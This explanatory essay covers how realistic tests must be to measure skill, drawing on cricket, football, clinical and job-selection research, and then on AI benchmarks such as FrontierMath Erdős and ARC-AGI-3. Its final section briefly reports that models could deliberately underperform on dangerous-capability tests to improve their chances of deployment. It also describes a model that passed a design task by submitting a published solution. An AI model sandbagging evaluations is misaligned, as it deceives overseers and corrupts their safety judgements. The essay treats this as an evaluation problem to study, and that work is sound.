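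Neither explanation easily accounts for skilled batters predicting better with a bat before they had seen any ball flight. Once the goggles went dark, moving could not show them anything new about the ball, and the movement pathway had no visible ball to follow. Perhaps preparing to hit makes batters attend to different parts of the bowler's action. They may also just have more practice at responding to what they see with strokes than with words. Even if that is the full explanation, spoken answers are still a poor test of skilled batters.

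### Keeping the information and the action

Action fidelity is the degree to which a performer acts the same way in a test as in the real situation. In 2011, Ross Pinder and colleagues combined this idea with a requirement that the test keep the information performers use to guide their actions in the real situation.

Removing information from a test can change how the performer moves. A bowling machine delivers a real ball at a realistic speed, but the batter can't see a bowler's run-up or arm. *Emergence of Skilled Behaviors in Professional, Amateur and Junior Cricket Batsmen* (Connor, Farrow and Renshaw, 2018) notes that batters move in fundamentally different ways against a machine than against a bowler. A researcher who didn't know which information was missing could still notice the change in movement and look for its cause.

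To notice when a test changes how people act, the researcher needs a record of how they act in practice. Stevenson, Smeeton and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing representative task design in cricket batting*, compared a laboratory task with batting against a bowler. Against the bowler, skilled batters mostly stepped forward to balls that landed within six metres of the wicket. If the same batters stepped back to those balls in a laboratory task, the task would have low action fidelity, even if they named every ball's direction correctly.

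Even if people move naturally in a test, they may not be using the right information. A batter might play normal strokes against a machine because he has learnt to watch the hand of the person feeding balls into it.

### Looking real

A test can look real and still leave out something important. Dicks and colleagues projected film of a real penalty taker at life size, but the goalkeepers looked at different things than when they faced a real kick. Even when the kicks were real, the goalkeepers saved 95% of them, many more than they would in a match. The researchers think this may be because they had told the kicker where to aim and not to deceive the goalkeeper. A goalkeeper's score in this test is a poor guide to how he would do against someone who pretends to shoot left and then shoots right.

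Other tests look unrealistic but keep the features that matter. Researchers got some of their best evidence about how batters read a bowler by using occlusion goggles, which black out the batter's vision in a way that never happens in a match. Connor and colleagues used mannequins as fielders, with cones and poles marking how much ground each could cover. Batters had to score as many runs as possible from 18 balls, so they needed to find the gaps, and the mannequins didn't have to look much like people for that. The six state-level batters scored more runs than the less skilled groups. The juniors were only about 14 years old, so the comparison with them is less informative about skill alone, although they also faced slower bowling.

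### Two views of film tests

Researchers in the expert performance tradition and ecological psychologists disagree about how much a test may leave out. Roughly, their positions are:

| | Expert-performance researchers | Ecological researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A good test | Reproduces the better performers' advantage | Keeps the link between what performers see and what they do |
| Film and simulation | Acceptable if scores separate known skill levels | Not acceptable as a test of skilled action if performers can't act on what they see |
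| Spoken answers and button presses | Acceptable on the same condition | Likely to measure a different skill |

In practice, the two approaches are closer than this suggests. In *Expertise and the Interaction between Different Perceptual-Cognitive Skills*, Roca and Williams (2016) write from the expert performance tradition but warn that removing key elements may force people to solve a task in ways they normally wouldn't. They describe experiments in which players looked at different things when recognising or recalling a pattern of play than when anticipating or making a decision. Dicks and colleagues accept that film may be useful for studying perception on its own. In *Ecological Validity, Representative Design, and Correspondence Between Experimental Task Constraints*, Araújo, Davids and Passos (2007) want researchers to be able to measure how closely a test corresponds to the real setting,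 rather than just assert that it does.

The main remaining disagreement is whether it is enough for a test to separate skill levels. It may not be, because the chess recall test separates masters from weaker players by measuring something they don't do in a game. But a film test that misses half of what makes batters good could still rank them correctly if the batters who are best at the measured half are also best at the other half. The ecological argument gives a reason to expect film tests to mislead, but researchers can only find out whether they do by comparing them with actual play, as they have in football.

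Training experiments provide some evidence for each side. In *An Expertise Approach to Training Anticipation Using Temporal Occlusion*, two groups of cricketers trained with occlusion, one of them while making batting movements. Both groups later moved their feet better when they couldn't see the ball's flight, but only the group that had trained with movement made better contact with the ball. That group also did better than an untrained group on a film test, so the test did detect some useful learning.

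### Removing one feature at a time

Researchers can settle some of these disputes by taking a task that reproduces skilled performance, removing only one feature, and comparing how the scores of skilled and less skilled people change. If everyone's score falls by the same amount, the feature affects how hard the task is but perhaps not who does best. If the skilled people's scores fall more, their advantage depends partly on that feature. The bat matters a lot in a test of how well batters read bowlers, because removing it makes only the skilled batters worse.

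Removing a feature sometimes makes a test useless. *Sources of information pick-up for anticipation by skilled cricket batsmen* reports that batters at every skill level did no better than guessing when they had only the bowler's movements to go on. All the groups did better than guessing once they also had information about the context. A test without context would therefore have ranked these batters by luck.

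Removing features one at a time can also mislead researchers when people can use one feature in place of another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batter predicts 80% of balls correctly when she can see the bowler's arm and knows the state of the match. Without the arm she gets 78%, and without the match information 77%, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters much. With neither, she gets 50%. Brunswik described this substitution of cues. To find such cases, researchers have to remove features in combination, which soon becomes a lot of work, because six features, each present or absent, make 64 versions of the test.

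A small experiment can also miss a feature that matters. If removing a feature lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%, a researcher needs about 1,100 balls in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if every ball counts as an independent trial. Dicks and colleagues assessed 120 penalties in each condition. That is enough to detect a large effect, but finding "no significant difference" in so few trials is a weak reason to leave a feature out of a test.

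The features that matter can also vary within a single sport. In a football experiment that Roca and Williams describe, players watched matches filmed from a central defender's position and reported their thoughts. Skilled players talked more about how other players were positioned relative to each other when the ball was far away, and more about opponents' and teammates' posture and what opponents were likely to do next when it was near. A test that showed only one nearby attacker might work quite well for close defending but miss most of what a defender needs when the ball is at the other end.

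### Time pressure, physical load and stakes

Time pressure is usually easy to keep. A tennis player who can think about a serve before answering may work out something she would not have time to use in a match. A researcher can require an answer by the time the ball would have reached her, then remove the deadline to see which players do better without it.

Physical load is harder to handle. Dicks and colleagues tested only one goalkeeper a day to avoid fatigue, which made the conditions easier to compare. In a penalty shoot-out, though, the goalkeeper has usually just played two hours of football. Schapschröer and colleagues concluded in their review that physical load affects skilled athletes' perceptual and cognitive performance, so tiredness may change how well a goalkeeper reads a kicker as well as how far he can dive. Researchers could test the same goalkeepers rested and after sprints.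 If the goalkeepers rank in the same order both times, a club that only wants to rank them can leave out the sprints.

Stakes are harder to reproduce. In a tennis experiment that Roca and Williams describe, anxiety affected how well skilled players used information about what was likely to happen in a given situation, but seemed to have less effect on how well they read an opponent's body. A low-stakes test could therefore overrate a player who relies heavily on working out the odds.

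Connor and colleagues tried to create some pressure by telling batters they would lose eight runs if they got out. Junior batters reported more nervousness than state-level ones, so the same test may not have put everyone under the same pressure. Losing eight imaginary runs is also much less frightening than losing a place in the team. A good score in a test without real stakes shows what a batter can do when little depends on it, and some batters will do much worse in a final.

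## Checking a test against performance in practice

A researcher who calls a batting test realistic may mean that it resembles batting in a match, that skilled batters beat novices at it, or that the batters who do best on it also score the most runs. These claims need different evidence. Resemblance is mostly a matter of judgement. To show that the test separates skill levels, the researcher compares groups known to differ in skill. To show that it predicts performance, she has to measure the same batters on the test and in matches, which usually takes far longer.

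Experts and novices differ in many ways that have nothing to do with skill, so a test can tell them apart without measuring skill. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* mentions a nickname for this problem, the "grey hair index". Counting grey hairs would separate senior surgeons from medical students quite well, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two surgeons. A film test of football could have a milder version of this problem if people get better at it just by spending years around the game.

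Checking that a test separates skill levels is still useful when building it, but passing this check is weak evidence that the test can rank people who are all fairly good.

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, follow Michael Kane's framework in recommending that testers list the assumptions between a test performance and a decision. An airline that tests our pilot in a simulator assumes that the marks capture how well she landed, that those landings represent what she would do across the simulator's range of winds, that she would do as well in an aircraft, and that this is a good enough reason to let her carry passengers. If two raters agree perfectly about her simulated landings, their agreement supports the assumption about the marks but not the assumption that she would do as well in an aircraft. Cook and Hatala also compare judging a test by its superficial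 appearance to judging a car's speed by its colour.

### Verisimilitude and veridicality

Neuropsychologists, who test people with brain injuries and mental illness, once used tests largely to work out which part of the brain was damaged. As brain scans took over that job, they increasingly had to advise on whether a patient could work, drive or live alone. According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, Franzen and Wilhelm proposed that a test for this purpose needs both verisimilitude, meaning that it resembles everyday tasks, and veridicality, meaning that its results predict everyday performance.

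*Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (Horan, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines verisimilitude as how closely a test's mental demands resemble those of everyday life. Veridicality is how strongly scores are related to measures of everyday functioning, such as whether someone lives independently or has a job. A researcher can judge verisimilitude by looking at the test, but needs data on patients' lives to measure veridicality.

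In a traditional test, a patient might match abstract symbols to numbers against the clock. Among people with schizophrenia, scores on such tests typically correlate 0.2 to 0.3 with everyday functioning. If scores and functioning both follow a bell curve, 40 to 44% of the people who score below the group's average would function better than its average. Horan and colleagues report that more lifelike tests often improve the prediction, but they stress that a closer resemblance to everyday tasks (verisimilitude) doesn't guarantee a better prediction of everyday functioning (veridicality).

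A test that once resembled everyday tasks can also become outdated. One widely used simulation asks patients to call directory assistance on a landline and pay a bill with a paper cheque. A young patient who has never done either might score badly even though she manages her money well on her phone.

Veridicality depends on which measure of everyday life the researcher chooses. *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia* describes a review of six studies of executive function tests. Scores were related to ratings by clinicians and relatives, but not to patients' own reports, probably because people often misjudge their own abilities. A researcher who had only self-reports might have concluded that the tests were useless.

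### Patients who failed at errands

Some people with frontal lobe damage do well on standard tests but have great difficulty in everyday life. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three patients with such damage. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function, although *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients* states that all three did.

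The researchers then gave the three people two tests that involved several fairly simple, open-ended tasks over 15 to 30 minutes. All three had severe difficulties, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. In one of the tests, which became known as the Multiple Errands Test, people go to a real shopping centre to buy particular items, write down certain information and get to particular places while following a set of rules.

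Shallice and Burgess ruled out memory or motivation problems as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it. Someone with this problem might plan to buy bread after posting a letter, then walk past the bakery.

Standard tests rarely require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to juggle competing tasks, according to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*. The examiner usually announces each task and says when to stop. This makes the test fairer, but it also provides reminders to patients who can't remind themselves. A clinician who inferred from these patients' scores that they could manage alone would be badly wrong, even if the intelligence tests measured their intelligence accurately.

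Three patients are enough to show that someone can score well and still have a serious problem, but not how often this happens. Running errands in a real shopping centre is also hard to standardise, because one patient may queue for ten minutes while the next walks straight to the till.

### Film tests of talented footballers

The errands test exposed a severe impairment, but predicting which of several very good performers is best requires a more sensitive test. Van Maarseveen, Oudejans and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual-cognitive skill and the in situ performance of soccer players*, examined whether film tests could make that prediction for 22 players from a national talent team. The players were girls and young women with an average age of 16, who trained 15 to 20 hours a week.

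The researchers used small-sided games to measure how well the players performed. In each game, three attackers faced two defenders and a goalkeeper on a pitch of 40 by 25 metres. The players rotated through all six positions. Over four and a half months, they played 733 short trials, an average of 34 per player in each position.

The researchers scored each action frame by frame from the video, using point values that two very experienced coaches had set in advance. A goal earned 12 points, a saved shot 9, and a pass to a teammate in a promising position 5. A defender lost 9 points for a foul in her own penalty area. In earlier work on talented young players, the system's scores had agreed moderately well with the head coach's judgements.

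The players also took three tests in front of a large screen, using 14 clips of similar games:

- In the anticipation test, the clip stopped just before, at or just after the moment when the player with the ball kicked it. The person taking the test chose whether that player would shoot, dribble, pass left or pass right.
- In the decision-making test, she chose what the player with the ball should do. Two coaches had agreed on the correct answers.
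- In the recall test, she placed markers on an empty pitch to show where the players and the ball had been.

None of the tests significantly predicted performance in the games. The correlation was 0.14 for anticipation, −0.20 for decision-making, and either 0.26 or 0.08 for recall, depending on how the researchers scored it. The recall scores measured error, so unless the researchers reversed them, players who remembered the positions less accurately did slightly better in the games.

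Scores on the three tests weren't significantly related to each other either. The players also looked at the film differently when they had to recall positions, for instance by spending less time on the player with the ball. These findings weaken some researchers' suggestion that anticipation is based on recall of positions.

One gaze measure did correlate with performance in the games, as players who did better spent less time watching the ball during the decision-making test (a correlation of −0.66). But the researchers had usable gaze data for only 13 players and reported 41 such correlations, about two of which would be expected to be significant by chance.

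van Maarseveen and colleagues consider four explanations for the lack of prediction. The tested skills may not matter in a game, the film tests may be too unlike playing, the tests may be too coarse to rank players of similar ability, or the scoring of the games may be at fault. They think the first is unlikely because experts consistently beat novices on such tests, and the last because the scoring had worked well before. They recommend testing players on the pitch, with real movements. This fits the earlier evidence that film and spoken answers hide part of the expert advantage, but their study didn't test whether tests with real movements would have predicted play any better.

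The study is also too small to show that film tests don't predict play. Two of the 22 players were injured and missed the games, which left 20. A study with 20 or 22 players would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about a quarter of the time. The researchers would have needed about 85 players for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the anticipation test runs from about −0.32 to 0.55, so that test could be useless or quite a good predictor.

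The players were also similar in ability, which would have weakened any correlation. If a film test correlated 0.5 with playing ability among all girls who play football, the correlation would be only about 0.19 in a group whose ability varied a third as much.

The anticipation test also shows little sign of having measured real differences between these players. When the clips stopped at the kick, the players got 71% right on average. If every player had a 71% chance of getting each of the 14 clips right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 10. Combining the three stopping points gave each player 42 answers, which reduces the effect of luck, but all the answers came from the same 14 scenes.

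So a club would be unwise to use these tests to choose among players who have already reached a national talent team. The study provides much less evidence about whether the tests would help a coach choose among 500 ordinary schoolchildren.

### Work samples and general ability tests

Employers have much more data on how well tests predict job performance, because they have tested people and rated their work for decades. One method is the work sample, in which someone does part of the job, such as typing a letter or repairing an engine. If resembling the job were enough to make a test predict well, work samples should predict performance much better than general ability tests.

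In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary that estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for general ability tests. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues later argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that many of the older estimates were much too high.

Their main objection concerns a statistical correction. An employer can only measure the job performance of people it hired. If it hired those with the best test scores, its employees' scores vary less than the applicants', and the correlation between scores and performance comes out too low, as it would among talented footballers. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. For general ability tests, the average correlation in the studies behind the older estimate was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings of job performance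 raised it to 0.36, and correcting for the narrower range of scores raised it to 0.51.

In most of those studies, however, researchers had tested current employees hired on some other basis, such as an interview. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants. If it hires on another measure that correlates 0.5 with the test, the figure is at least 90% unless the employer hires fewer than about one applicant in ten. The older correction would make sense only if the original basis for hiring had correlated at least 0.8 with the test, which Sackett and colleagues find implausible.

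Their revised estimates for some common methods are below. The last column is calculated on the assumption that scores and job performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Share of above-average scorers who are above average at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
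| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. Sackett and colleagues replaced the older figure, which came from a 1974 review, with one from a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies. The meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for errors in measuring job performance.

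Some other selection researchers think the revised estimates are too low, partly because Sackett and colleagues usually did not correct for the narrower range of scores. But even with the largest correction they consider plausible, the estimates rise only to 0.36 for work samples, 0.34 for general ability tests and 0.45 for structured interviews, and their order stays the same.

On either set of figures, work samples predict job performance about as well as general ability tests, although they look far more like the job. They do seem more dependable across settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about 90% of settings, the correlation with job performance exceeds 0.21 for work samples and 0.13 for general ability tests.

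Work samples may also measure skill better than these correlations suggest. Researchers often use supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, but in the American military project these ratings were only weakly related to soldiers' hands-on scores. The correction for unreliable ratings doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for random errors, not for supervisors who consistently rate the wrong thing.

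An employer choosing among beginners should be more cautious about using work samples. In 53 of the 54 studies, the researchers tested people who already had the job, so the results provide little evidence about applicants who have yet to learn it.

### Typical and maximum performance

A realistic test can also predict poorly because people don't always work as well as they can. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' typical performance, measured on ordinary shifts, with their maximum performance, measured when they knew they were being assessed and were trying their hardest. The two were only weakly related, even though the task was the same.

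Most tests measure something close to maximum performance. The person knows about the test, accepts that she should do her best, and has to concentrate for only a short time. Here is an invented example with two cashiers:

| | Items per minute in a five-minute test | Items per minute over a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier A | 30 | 18 |
| Cashier B | 26 | 22 |

The test correctly shows that A can scan faster. But a shop that wants short queues should hire B, unless it can find out why A slows down and fix it. Making the test more like a real checkout, with real groceries and a real till, wouldn't help if A still knew someone was timing her.

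*Marrying Past and Present Neuropsychology* notes that clinical examiners usually test people in a quiet room without distractions, which may bring out their best performance but makes it harder to predict how they will manage elsewhere. Horan and colleagues list motivation, social support and money among the influences on everyday functioning in schizophrenia, so even a perfect test of what patients can do would not fully predict how they function in daily life.

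Maximum performance is usually better evidence of capability than typical performance. An airline that wants to know whether a pilot can land in a strong crosswind should make sure she is trying her best. If it wants to know whether she follows the checklist on her fourth flight of the day, it would learn more from routine flight recordings than from any announced test.

### How many cases a realistic test needs

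Realistic tasks take time, so few of them fit into a test. Medical examiners have found that one task is usually not enough to show how good someone is. A doctor who diagnoses one patient well may do badly with the next, perhaps because she has seen many cases of the first illness and none of the second. Examiners call this case specificity. According to *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, correlations between candidates' scores on different cases rarely exceed 0.1 to 0.3.

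In *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024) studied a highly realistic exam for intensive-care specialists in Australia and New Zealand. Each candidate sees two real patients in intensive care, spending ten minutes examining each patient and then ten minutes discussing the patient with two examiners. The examiners are different for each patient. A pass means that an examiner would be comfortable leaving the candidate in charge of the unit with minimal supervision.

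Marks from examiners who watched the same case correlated at 0.91, though the examiners had discussed their marks before finalising them. Candidates' scores on their two cases correlated at only 0.30. Differences between candidates accounted for 25% of the variation in marks, while differences between cases, including how well a case suited a particular candidate, accounted for 63%. Candidates described the difficulty of their cases as a "lucky dip", and these figures seem to support that description.

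Adding cases helps because the luck partly averages out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with *k* cases when scores on any two cases correlate *r*:

*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.15, then 15% of the variance in scores on one case reflects stable differences between people, and 85% is specific to the case. Adding up ten cases makes the stable part of each person's score ten times as large, so its variance becomes 100 times as large, or 100 × 0.15 = 15. The case-specific parts are independent, so their variances add up to 10 × 0.85 = 8.5. Reliability is the stable share of the total variance, 15 / 23.5, or about 0.64.

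Examiners usually want a reliability of at least 0.80 for important decisions. With *r* at 0.15, that takes 23 cases. The number depends heavily on the correlation, as these calculations for cases lasting half an hour show:

| Correlation between two cases | Reliability of ten cases | Cases needed for 0.80 | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 36 | 18 hours |
| 0.15 | 0.64 | 23 | 11.5 hours |
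| 0.20 | 0.71 | 16 | 8 hours |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 10 | 5 hours |

The formula agrees fairly well with results from real exams. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* reports an average correlation of 0.21 between cases in an exam with 21 written cases. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.85 for that exam, and the researchers measured 0.83. For the intensive-care exam, Hoffman and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.42 for two cases and estimated that candidates would need 11 cases to reach 0.80. That would take nearly four hours per candidate, with two examiners and a different patient for each case.

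Case specificity is stronger in some exams than in others. In *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study, differences between cases accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest came from the items within each case. Scoring more items per case could therefore make that exam more reliable. An examiner needs to estimate the sources of variation from a trial run before deciding what to add.

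Short questions take much less time than realistic cases, so a realistic test can easily be less reliable than a test of short questions that takes equally long. Suppose an hour is enough for either two realistic cases that correlate 0.15 with each other or 60 short questions that correlate only 0.05 with each other. The reliability is 0.26 for the cases and 0.76 for the questions.

But the cases could still predict practice better than the questions. The correlation between a test and practice is the correlation that a perfectly reliable version of the test would have, multiplied by the square root of the actual test's reliability. If that ideal correlation is 0.8 for the cases and 0.4 for the questions, the actual correlations are about 0.41 and 0.35, so the two cases predict practice better even though luck affects their scores so much. If the questions' ideal correlation were 0.5, their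 actual correlation would be 0.44, and they would be the better predictor. An evaluator with only an hour for testing therefore has to consider both realism and reliability when choosing between them.

Examiners can also save time by varying the number of cases each candidate gets. Hoffman and colleagues suggest extra cases for candidates whose results are close to the pass mark, since a few more cases are unlikely to change the decision for someone far above or below it. They also suggest counting cases that trainees complete during training, which would spread the testing over several years instead of a single day.

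## Whether the method carries over to AI systems

An evaluator of an AI system has to infer capability from performance, just as an airline does with a pilot. But psychologists developed representative tasks for people, and the method takes five things for granted:

1. Someone has a record of superior performance before the test.
2. The evaluator knows which constraints the skill relies on.
3. The test situations are new to the performer.
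4. The performer stays much the same and tries to do the task as intended.
5. There is a settled population of real situations for the test to represent.

Any of these can fail for an AI system. Evaluators usually test AI with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can score. The performer in such a test is the AI model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions.

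### Records of success

An expert has usually built up a record of work by the time a psychologist studies them, but a newly trained model has none. Its developer may also want to test it before anybody uses it.

The successes that companies announce are a poor substitute. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released. They included solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), mostly following Terence Tao, points out that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost or how much mathematicians helped. A list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, just as the record of the investor who beat the market ten years running is hard to interpret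 without knowing how many other investors tried.

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems and the rules in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

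Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and variations in the harness. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

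All these attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each and solved none.

The benchmark scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would solve both about half the time. The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 again in all eight further attempts, always for under $300, while the other models all failed at both.

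The best answer to the objection that a new model has no track record is that evaluators can build one in days. They can restart the model with no memory of its earlier attempts and have it try the same task again, which they couldn't do with a mathematician who remembers how she proved a theorem.

A developer's deployment logs are another kind of record, and can show what people asked a system to do in real work and what it did. An evaluator can find situations that recur in an earlier model's logs and test a new model on them before its release. But the logs don't always show whether the work was good, since a programmer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

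### What the harness leaves out

Sports researchers could guess that a bat matters to a batter. It is harder to guess what an AI system relies on, because the system may depend on something with no obvious human counterpart.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much this can matter. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results from September 2026 with two harnesses, at several settings for how much reasoning the model does:

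| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

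Astra's best scores on the same games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two setups differ in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, so it loses its reasons for each move unless it has written them down. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

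ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, according to its testing policy, so small differences in the table may be luck. The gap between the harnesses is too consistent to be explained by chance.

ARC Prize treats Standard scores as comparable because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so a developer can't raise its model's score by writing better memory software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

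But the same conditions may disadvantage some models more than others, as small print does people with poor eyesight. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made this case in July. At the time, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to use retained reasoning, and its products retain it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support this argument.

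ARC Prize has a good reason to distrust special harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers 2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, with a hand-built harness, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game and 0% in an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill must have come from the people who built the harness. This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI designed its memory features for general use and Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize keeps private.

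Both figures measure capability, but under different conditions. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival, and the 99.9% figure for judging how well Astra can learn a new game as OpenAI deploys it.

Evaluators can't know in advance every feature a model relies on, but they can change features one at a time and rerun the test. This is usually much easier than it was for the cricket researchers. OpenAI changed two settings, so the tripled score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

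### Budgets and answer formats

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe other obstacles that can lower a model's score but aren't part of the competence being tested. One is too little computation. They discuss an experimental model that had to fill in a blank in a passage about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars: the writer needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few internal steps the model favoured "jars", but with more steps it switched to "glow sticks", the correct answer. An evaluator who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't work out the sentence.

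In the Erdős benchmark, an accidental increase in the budget affected the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by removing a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405, which lowered the score from 3 of 68 to 2. They note that the correction is imperfect because when Astra had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have paced its work differently with the right figure.

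The answer format is probably a bigger obstacle. Epoch mentions an earlier OpenAI result on an Erdős conjecture. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. A model might find the right argument for one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Failure on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks mathematical ability, even though success is very strong evidence of it.

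Researchers had a similar dispute in 2025 over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles were large enough. Critics replied that the models had to list every move. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need over a million, far more than the models could write out. They also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle had no solution.

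The critics were right about the largest puzzles. But the models also failed with ten discs, which need only 1,023 moves, so the limit on length can't explain every failure. Those models are long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. An evaluator should still check that a correct answer exists and fits in the space allowed.

### Whether the test is new to the model

Chess researchers use unpublished games so that players can't remember the moves. This is harder to arrange for a model trained on a large share of the internet, and outsiders often can't inspect its training data.

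Open problems make good test items because there is no published answer for a model to reproduce, but this holds only until someone solves them. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. OpenAI had solved many of these at once when it released over 700 proofs that month. Future models may be trained on these solutions.

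Epoch plans to remove any problem solved before a new model's training data ends, then compare all the models on the rest. This is sensible, but it tends to remove the easiest problems. If Epoch removed all 17 solved problems, including the two that Astra solved in the benchmark run, the five original models would all score 0 out of 51. The remaining problems could still show that a new model is much better, but they would no longer distinguish Astra from the other four.

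ARC Prize keeps its test games private. It still has to send them to the companies whose models it tests, so it requires those companies to agree not to retain the data. It acknowledges that some data could leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

A model can also look up or remember an answer to a task that was meant to require original work. Shao, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test makes that capability necessary for success. In one task, a model had to design an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts items in order. It submitted a published design and got full marks, and the records showed no sign that it had searched for a design of its own. Knowing the literature is also useful, but the task was meant to test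 original design.

### Whether the model tries to do the task

An AI model is in some ways a more stable performer than a person, because it doesn't get tired and doesn't learn from one question to the next unless the test harness allows it. But testers can be much less sure that it is trying to do the task as intended.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, as the research on supermarket cashiers showed. But psychologists can usually assume that someone taking a test wants to do well. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people instruct them to or by their own choice. A model might do this to improve its chances of being deployed. A low score would then be almost no evidence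 that the model lacks the capability.

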